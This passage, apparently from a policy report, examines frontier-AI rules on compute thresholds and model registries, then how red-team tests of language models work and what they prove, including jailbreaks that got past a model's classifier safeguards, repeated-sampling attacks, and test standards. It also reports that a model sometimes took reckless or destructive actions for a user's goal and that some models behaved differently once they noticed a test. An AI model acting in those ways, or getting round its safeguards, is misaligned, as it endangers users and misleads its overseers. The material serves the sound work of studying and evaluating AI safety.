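The total exceeds New York's threshold by only 8%, and the formula is approximate. An estimate 10% lower would be 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and the company would not have to register. National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum. The statute does not require them to send these calculations to DIGIT, so the office may not know when a company's own estimate falls just below the threshold.

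### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a second firm carries out the later training in this example. Under New York's rules for counting compute in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), the resulting model's total is 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The original company used 4.8 × 10^25 operations and the second firm 6 × 10^25, so neither meets it alone. On a literal reading, there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. A court might avoid this result by counting the original run towards the second firm's total, or DIGIT could try to settle the point in its regulations.

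The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address this case. A firm that modifies a model becomes responsible for the new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. A third of 4.8 × 10^25 is 1.6 × 10^25, so the second firm would have to notify the Commission. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its customer-service records would use far less, so the rule would not apply to it.

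Distillation is harder to cover with a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute. A student with 5 × 10^10 active parameters, trained on 10^13 tokens, needs about 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the AI Act's preamble, the compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts. If the teacher in the example above wrote a trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per active parameter per token, this would add 8 × 10^23 operations, for a total of about 3.8 × 10^24, still less than half the EU threshold.

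Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the version of the act Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Hochul had made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, has no distillation clause. In the EU, the Commission could still designate a capable distilled model as a systemic risk, but only if it knew the model existed.

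Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer in New York or the EU. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, and the EU's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk. It is less clear who must register when someone else runs a copy. New York forbids large frontier developers from operating a model without a current statement, but the clause on daily penalties applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The ban therefore does not apply to a cloud company that hosts a downloaded copy, but the penalty might.

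New York's register, like China's, records little about new versions of a model. A developer's own safety framework defines which modifications are substantial enough to require a new transparency report, and the registration statement stays the same. The European Commission's guidelines treat later work by the same developer on the same main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer could therefore improve a model greatly through reinforcement learning without making a new notification.

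New York's duties begin with training, so they apply to a model used only by the developer's staff if there is a connection to the state. A model trained in Texas but used by engineers in Manhattan is arguably operating partly in New York. The EU's position is less settled. The AI Act mainly governs models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes some purely internal uses, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Courts can use the preamble to interpret the Act's articles, but it cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

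### The argument for a national model registry

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a national registry in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly and helped write the more detailed Convergence Analysis design a year later. The later design therefore continues the argument of the 2023 proposal and is not independent support for it.

Hadfield's argument starts from the premise that governments lack information about the technology they may need to regulate. Besides the difficulty of predicting what a new model can do, Hadfield gives two reasons why this information is especially hard to get for frontier models. The models have countless uses, so rules for particular products don't cover the underlying technology. Companies also keep their methods secret, whereas patent holders must disclose how their inventions work. Even developers that publish their models'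 weights often withhold their data and training methods. The premise is well supported, although New York and California now require companies to publish some of what they know.

The next premise is that registration is an ordinary first step in governing a risky industry. McKernon and colleagues point to American registers of drugs, food producers and products containing nuclear material, and to the EU's register of chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities of more than one tonne a year. These examples show that governments can run large registers and protect commercial secrets. But officials also inspect nuclear manufacturers, evaluate chemical submissions and restrict dangerous substances, so the comparison is less helpful for a register without such powers.

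Hadfield also argues that registration can begin before experts agree on how dangerous AI is. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, believe that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while LeCun thinks such fears are ridiculous. A ban would require officials to take a side, whereas a registry's threshold only has to mark the limit of what the government knows. The 2023 proposal placed it just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. This is a good argument for collecting information, although the same lack of knowledge would be a poor reason for a ban.

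The benefits also have to outweigh the drawbacks. Under the Convergence design, developers would report only what they already know: a model's size, training compute, data sources, general architecture, test results, security and monitoring. Most of this would stay confidential. They would not have to pass a test or wait for permission. The paperwork would be modest for a company that can afford frontier training. The larger drawback may be the risk of theft, because one government database would describe every leading developer's methods and defences.

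Finally, under both proposals, buyers would help enforce the rules. A business that bought access to a frontier model would have to check that the model was registered, much as American employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Developers who failed to register would lose sales. Officials could also suspend a model's registration if it proved dangerous, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Software might check the registration each time a customer's program called the model.

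The off-switch would make registration more powerful than simple disclosure. A developer could enter the market without approval, but officials could remove its model by suspending its entry in the register. They would need criteria for suspension, and the developer would want a way to appeal, as under a licence. The off-switch would not work on copies of an open-weight model that users had already downloaded.

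New York adopted little of this design. A buyer could check the developer's name on DIGIT's public list but is not required to, and the act gives DIGIT no power to suspend an entry.

### Whether a register would work

Opponents can object first that training compute is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data may be more useful to a weapon-maker than a much larger general chatbot. McKernon and colleagues accept that compute is only a stand-in, but considered tests of capability too immature in 2024 to replace it. In their example thresholds, a model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

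- at least 10^26 training operations;
- at least 10^14 training tokens;
- at least 10^12 active parameters;
- at least 10^23 operations, together with training mainly on data from a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a demonstrated ability to make such work easier.

These conditions cover some models that a compute threshold alone would miss. A model with 10^12 active parameters trained on 10^13 tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations and would qualify on size. The model in the worked example, before its later training, would meet none of the first three conditions. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If training efficiency tripled every year, then in about two years a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations would achieve as much as a run of 10^26 does now. The paper therefore calls for continual revision of the thresholds, which requires officials who already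 understand the newest models.

Register entries can also go out of date. To limit paperwork, the Convergence design groups similar models into families, and a developer would submit a complete new entry only when a version exceeded the family's previous best by 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. If officials compared each version with the one before, a company could double its compute through five successive 15% increases without having to submit a complete new entry. The design reduces this problem by requiring developers to review their entries twice a year and to start a new family for any model deployed more than two years after the first registration. It would be simpler to compare each new version with the last complete entry.

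The objection that a register without powers changes little applies most clearly to New York. McKernon and colleagues concede that developers have reasons to avoid reporting and that, without penalties, a register may be inaccurate. They propose fines based on a percentage of turnover, because a fixed fine that would ruin a small developer may barely affect a large one. New York instead chose a fixed fine of $1,000 a day. The Attorney General's larger penalties and the embarrassment of being missing from a public list may matter more to OpenAI or Google than this fine.

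A register also needs people who can use it. Kolt and colleagues list four qualities a government body needs to receive such reports: secure systems, technical skill, the authority to act and independence. Without enough skilled staff, an office could collect detailed model entries and still fail to notice that one described a serious risk.

Existing public registers suggest that missing entries would be a problem too. In December 2022, the Dutch government launched a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 public organisations and counted 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of these systems were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433.

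The Dutch figure probably overstates how much a frontier register would miss. Agencies were not legally required to register, and the survey included experiments as well as systems in regular use. There are also far fewer frontier developers than government offices, and their largest models attract worldwide attention. But the auditors found the gap by asking organisations what they used. DIGIT can check its list of companies against news reports and published accounts. To find a model that a registered company trained but never released, it would have to rely on the company's confidential risk summaries, an incident report or a whistleblower.

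## What a red-team test can and cannot show

Officials can look up a developer's name and address in a register, but they can learn how a model responds to misuse only if someone tries to misuse it. Red-team testers can prove that a model has a fault by reproducing the failure in front of the developer. Developers often present a test that finds no faults as evidence of safety, but red-team testing is much worse at proving that none exist.

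### From war games to language models

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of having someone play the enemy back centuries, to warfare and religion. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for staff who modelled Soviet behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea to think through how an adversary might attack their systems.

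In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise up to that time. Participants attacked a range of models, but each participant could complete only one task, in roughly 30 to 50 minutes. Feffer and colleagues found that short sessions push testers towards faults that are quick to produce, so a risk that takes days to explore may go untested. Other researchers who studied the exercise, cited in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), argued that red-teaming cannot properly assess harms that depend on how people and institutions use AI.

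Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues objected that this left open the main questions of which flaws to look for, who should look for them, with what resources, and what to do with the findings.

### A test from start to finish

In June 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company and several outside groups tested whether people could use Fable 5 for cyberattacks.

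The testers targeted a set of safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one forbidden task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all such tasks and so allows harm on a larger scale. Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to be perfect, but expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

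The company then wrote realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or developing ransomware. It chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that if Fable 5 failed one, the cause was probably its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

Testers got different kinds of access. The UK AI Security Institute received the final launch version of the safeguards and could test them however it liked. Anthropic and the company Gray Swan also ran a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding faults. In the public part, contestants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with similar safeguards, while a smaller private group attacked Fable 5 itself. Contestants could not heavily automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked.

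| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
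| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one approach, about five on another | One exploit of a browser flaw and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 exchanges per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

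A red-team test also needs a way to judge whether an apparent success counts. In the bounty, an attack counted only if the target model did all the important intellectual work itself. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used software to make hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful requests, and three other AI models voted on each apparent success.

The wording of a red-team report affects what readers conclude. In a launch statement that ITPro quoted, Anthropic wrote that the bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The system card gives the same result with caveats, including that the public contestants attacked an older model. It also says that the British testers, who had broken part of the safeguards within hours, were still working when the model went on sale.

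Fable 5's safeguards were fixed and retested sooner than Anthropic had planned. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The model returned on 1 July.

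A retest should also cover faults from earlier rounds, because changing a model can bring them back. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in previous models and ran new automated attacks.

### How red-teaming differs from related tests

Anthropic's system card also contains benchmark results. In CyberGym, the underlying model got one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks and reproduced the specified software flaw in 83.8% of them. A red-teamer, by contrast, chooses what to try and may attack the whole product around the model, as Microsoft's testers describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Automated attacks blur the distinction between red-teaming and benchmarking, because software can run thousands of them and produce a score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach"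 that can prepare the way for quantitative tests.

In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a computer system. A red team starts with an adversary and works out what they might want and how they might get it. The two overlap in practice, but for a frontier model they usually have different targets. Penetration testers might try to reach the servers that hold Fable 5's weights, while a red team tries to make Fable 5 itself help with an attack.

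Unlike auditors, who check against set requirements and reach a verdict, a red team has no complete list of requirements, and what it finds depends on the skill and imagination of its members. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from security researchers that treating red-teaming as an audit can make people share less about their weaknesses. An engineer who expects a pass or fail mark has a reason to steer testers away from the weakest part of the system.

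*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and for rarely testing what the same person could have done with a search engine. An uplift study uses a comparison group without the model to measure how much the model helps people do something dangerous. In one such study, reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

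Red-team results and uplift results therefore give a regulator different information. A jailbreak may produce nothing that an attacker could not easily find elsewhere, while a model that could give a novice a great deal of dangerous help may have safeguards that keep nearly everyone from getting it. Anthropic made a rough comparison of this kind after the Amazon report and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it did not measure what people could do with the models.

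### How long safeguards hold

By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its testers could then get forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Because the testers always succeeded eventually, the time they took was the more informative result. With one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. With a model released six months later, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long by the institute's estimate.

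Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and much less time on other harmful subjects. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributed the improvement mainly to the effort companies put into their safeguards.

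Results from 2026 show the same mix of progress and failure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. By September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model.

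Hours of expert effort are a useful measure because they reflect how much work an attacker would have to do, but they also depend on the tester's experience and tools. The institute warned that its times for Fable 5 were not comparable with those for other models, since it had to adapt its methods to long, multi-step tasks.

### From a clean result to a claim of safety

If experts attack a model and find nothing serious, that does not by itself show the model is safe. The conclusion depends on several other premises, any of which can be false.

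Relying on a red-team test means assuming that the experts tested the system the public will use. Most of the attempts to get past Fable 5's defences were made on Opus 4.8 with similar defences, and Anthropic acknowledged that the two were not identical. Even when testers have the right version, the developer may change it the following week, as Anthropic did when it replaced a classifier in June.

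The results also depend on which harms the experts look for. A team that spends a month on biological weapons learns little about fraud. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Safeguards can also differ greatly within a subject. The British institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak while blocking others in the same category.

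A test that finds no serious fault is reassuring only if the experts were likely to find one that existed. The tests of Fable 5 give a reason to doubt that they would. Roughly 1,000 hours of public effort produced two narrow jailbreaks, while the British team got answers to a range of harmful questions within a few hours. The public contestants faced a slightly different system and had to complete whole tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but skill and access plainly mattered. Anthropic has reported that showing government testers the classifiers' scores helped them refine their attacks, and that long collaborations uncovered more complex faults than single tests.

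A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The British institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied largely on what models wrote in their reasoning, so it could have missed a model that did not write down its intention.

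Whether a finding is "serious" is also a matter of judgement. The US government thought the Amazon finding serious enough to restrict the model, whereas Anthropic considered it minor because it revealed no ability that weaker models lacked. SecurityWeek reported another dispute that week, in which Anthropic rejected an outsider's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. There was no agreed scale for settling such disagreements.

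Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, from informational to critical. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated informational, so its rating can change as those tools improve, even if the model stays the same. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

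Finally, a model can resist every attacker and still cause harm. According to its system card, Fable 5's underlying model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, even when nobody was trying to misuse it. A cyber red team that tests only the safeguards would not find this behavior.

Because of these gaps, the developer can conclude only that particular experts, with the time and access they had, found no fault they considered serious. That is still useful to know if the experts were good, because less skilled attackers would probably need longer to find one.

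### What a clean result is worth in numbers

Statistics can make the conclusion more exact, at least for ordinary use. If a model fails in a share *p* of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tries is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the failure rate *p* is about 0.003, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tries is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tries can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives this limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

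At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day. A test of 1,000 tries without a failure cannot rule out that many, though the true number could be far lower, even zero. Testers would need about 30 million tries without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one failure a day.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass with no failures:

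| True failure rate | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, so a model that fails once in 10,000 tries would probably pass it. A clean result is, however, strong evidence against common failures. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. After 520 tries without a failure, the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the worse rate falls only to about 44%.

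Real tests provide weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because many prompts are variations on one another. If 1,000 prompts come in groups of ten, with a mild correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they provide about as much information as 526 independent prompts. The upper limit then rises to roughly 0.6%.

An expert's campaign needs a different calculation because each attempt is based on the answer to the last. Kaur therefore counts 100 such attempts as one trial. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose the expert would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, and a model is equally likely to be either. If the expert fails, the chance that the model is unsafe drops from 50% to 10%. If the expert would also break 85% of acceptable models, it drops only to 40%. Developers could estimate the 90% figure by letting the expert attack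 a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur found that they almost never publish such a result.

All these calculations treat failures as chance events, but adversaries do not choose their attacks at random. They look for weak points, learn from refusals and share what works. In the automated study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers, while fixed disguises almost never worked. Anyone who finds or copies a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly, so the failure rate for them may be close to 100%, even if it is one in a million for everyone else.

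Testers also do not know how closely their prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

### The charge of security theatre

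Feffer and colleagues published the best-known criticism of AI red-teaming in 2024. They examined six exercises: one each at Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepMind, two at Anthropic, and the one at DEF CON. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold a model. Testers published specific examples in only half the cases, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. The researchers also reviewed 104 papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming is or who should do it. They concluded that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

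Part of their explanation was that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because the company wants to sell the model. Outside testers may be more willing to recommend it but usually lack the power to stop the company.

Some of this has changed. Anthropic published the hours, attempts and caveats of its 2026 tests, and the Amazon finding led to Fable 5's removal from the market, although the government forced that decision. Reporting is still generally poor. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harmful-response rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and attempts.

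Defenders of red-teaming can reply that finding faults is useful even if it proves nothing about safety. Feffer and colleagues accept much of this, because red-teaming uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed in every case they studied. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. A developer who learns of a fault from a tester can fix it before a criminal finds it. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours of expert effort came after companies added layers of safeguards and began finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster.

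This is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to repair models. But it depends on somebody making the repair, and a developer cannot repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It also does not help a developer who wants to use a clean result to certify that a model is safe. For harms too rare to show up in any practical number of tries, Kaur proposes that developers state openly that a clean result cannot establish safety, and name the other evidence they rely on.

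## Why results from different test standards cannot be compared

A regulator can use two red-team reports to rank models only if both teams counted the same things as failures, made a similar effort and attacked systems with similar safeguards. Current standards specify few of these details. Some list the harms to look for, some describe good testing practice, and very few set a result that a model must reach. A pass rate of 93% under one scheme and a grade of "very good" under another are not on a common scale. Two laboratories can also get very different results from the same model under the same scheme.

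### What the main schemes require

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists twelve risks and suggests ways to test for them, but each organisation decides how much testing is enough. NIST has also outlined a standard for testing and evaluating AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a research institute under China's industry ministry, described the outline in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* as an attempt to build a unified framework.

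Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools". The Act does not specify those protocols. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards for the Act, but mainly for high-risk systems such as hiring software. Most of the detail for frontier models therefore comes from the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply.

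The international bodies ISO and IEC have written guidelines on testing AI and a standard for managing it, ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can certify that a company has a working system for finding and treating risks, but the certificate doesn't include a score for any model. The Chinese academy observed that developers struggle to turn such abstract requirements into practical steps. MLCommons, an industry consortium, instead grades each system using its AILuminate benchmark.

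| | Harms that count | Who tests, and with what access | What passes | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2024 profile | Twelve risks, including weapons information, false answers and loss of privacy | The organisation itself, with outsiders if it wishes | No set level | Nothing required |
| EU AI Act and Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The developer, usually with outside evaluators, who need enough access for the test | The developer sets its own limits | A summary where necessary; the full report goes to the AI Office |
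| China's standard | 31 types of risk, from subversion to breaches of privacy | The provider or a firm it hires, with access to the provider's own model | At least 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusals | No test results; the assessment goes to officials with the filing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks that the organisation identifies | The organisation; an auditor checks its procedures | A working management system | Nothing required |
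| AILuminate | Twelve categories of hazard | MLCommons, through prompts and answers | Grades from poor to excellent | Grades |

The lists of harms overlap little. A model that explains how to organise a banned protest could fail a question in China but raise no concern under the EU's Code. The Code's central concerns include a model's ability to escape its developer's control, which matches none of China's 31 types of harm. The pass levels also differ widely. AILuminate reserves its top grade for systems that give bad answers less than 0.1% of the time, while China's standard accepts up to 10%.

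### China's pass mark

China's standard has the most detailed numbers, so it is the best case for examining what a pass means in practice. The first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main thresholds.

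A provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types of risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types that concern political content, violence, false information and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14, which include trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The provider must update the bank at least once a month.

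The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and people check the answers. At least 90% of these answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The provider repeats the exercise with software checking the answers. The 2024 text required separate samples for keyword checks and for a classification model, but the 2025 text combines the two methods.

Another part of the Chinese test measures refusals. The provider writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion and gender. It samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would fail this part of the test.

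With a sample of 1,000, the 90% threshold allows 100 unacceptable answers, and an insult about someone's home region counts as much as an incitement to terrorism. If a bank of 2,000 has the minimum of 20 questions on trade secrets, a model that fails all of them loses about one percentage point. It could fail every question on nine of the 14 smaller types, 180 questions in all, and still score about 91%. Similarly, in the refusal test, a model that never refused questions on one of the 17 types could still refuse 96% of the whole set.

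A red team searching for one severe failure tests whether any route to a dangerous answer exists. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 97% of the sampled questions, but an expert then finds a phrase that makes it explain how to produce a nerve agent. The model would pass the Chinese standard and fail the red team's. A second model might score only 85% because it often repeats stereotypes, yet give no useful help with weapons, so the two methods would rank the models in opposite orders.

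In its 2024 text, TC260 told providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions for these abilities, and the passage does not appear among the requirements of the 2025 standard. Instructions for making weapons might fall under the catch-all type for content that other laws prohibit, but a provider needs only 50 questions for that type.

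Even two Chinese pass rates are hard to compare, because each provider writes its own questions. One company's 96% may reflect a safer model or easier questions. A provider may also assess itself. Under the 2024 text, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for legal compliance had to sign the report. This makes them accountable but does not make the questions harder. Jia Kai (2024), a public policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, noted in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that the 2024 document was not mandatory. Jia also thought it was not settled how officials should use its verdicts of "conforms" and "does not conform", or how to judge whether a self-assessment was valid.

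The standard is still useful as a quality check for a mass-market service. A random sample of 1,000 answers gives a fairly stable estimate of how often the service produces ordinary bad content, and the limit on wrongful refusals discourages providers from making a model useless in order to pass.

### One attempt or a hundred

Laboratories also differ in whether they count single attempts or repeated ones, which is how Heron's 3% could become 95%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

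1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

Suppose two laboratories test the same model with the same 200 forbidden requests. The first tries each request once, succeeds twice and reports a success rate of 1%. The second tries each request up to 100 times, succeeds at least once with about 127 of them and reports 63%. Both laboratories report their results honestly, but the second result makes the model look about sixty times as vulnerable.

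Whether a model passes a test can depend on how many times testers ask each question. A model that gives an acceptable answer 99% of the time easily passes a 90% threshold when testers ask each question once. If they ask each question ten times and count any bad answer as a failure, the model scores about 90.4%. With an eleventh attempt, it scores 89.5% and fails. China's standard does not specify how many times to ask each question.

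A reader cannot convert one laboratory's figure into the other's with the formula alone, because an average does not show how the successes are spread across requests. In the example, every request had a 1% chance of success. A model that always complies with two of the 200 requests and never with the other 198 also has a 1% success rate for single attempts, but its rate is still 1% after 100 attempts at each request. To tell the two models apart, a reader needs the results for each request.

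In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The study had generated 392 answers to each request with the new attack and picked the most harmful, but had generated only one with the older attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the figures could not show which attack was better.

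The researchers then tested repetition alone. They put 160 requests from another study to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, without any jailbreak. They asked each one 50 times with the randomness of the answers turned up. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. Different judges scored the two sets of results, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some sophisticated attacks work little better than asking repeatedly.

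### Judges, requests and safeguards

Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is harmful. Large tests usually leave this to another AI model, and its mistakes affect the score. The observed success rate depends on the true rate and on two properties of the judge:

observed rate = (share of harmful answers it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

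*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two equally safe systems that each produce harmful answers half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. It catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the observed rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the observed rate is 60%. The second system looks considerably worse only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on it. Using the same judge for both systems and checking that its overall accuracy is equal does not prevent this.

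In one study, Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had an unusual way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for harm. Some attacks also make the target model produce nonsense, which certain judges count as a success.

The requests used in a test may not measure what their labels suggest. The 160 requests in the jailbreak study were all supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, the Microsoft researchers judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate in that category is therefore weak evidence about safety. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) argued in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that tests must also suit the product. A bank's chatbot needs requests about banking, so its score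 is not comparable with that of a chatbot for another purpose. They also warned that a score from one test session may not recur in the next.

Safeguards around the model can change the result even more. China's standard applies its 90% threshold to the model's output before any filter alters it, while many red teams test the finished product, filters included. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 95% of those answers. Testing the model alone gives an attack success rate of 20%, and testing the product gives 1%. Both figures are useful to a regulator, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter, while ordinary customers would use the product. But comparing the result for one company's product with the result for another's unfiltered model would be meaningless.

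### What national institutes found when they tested together

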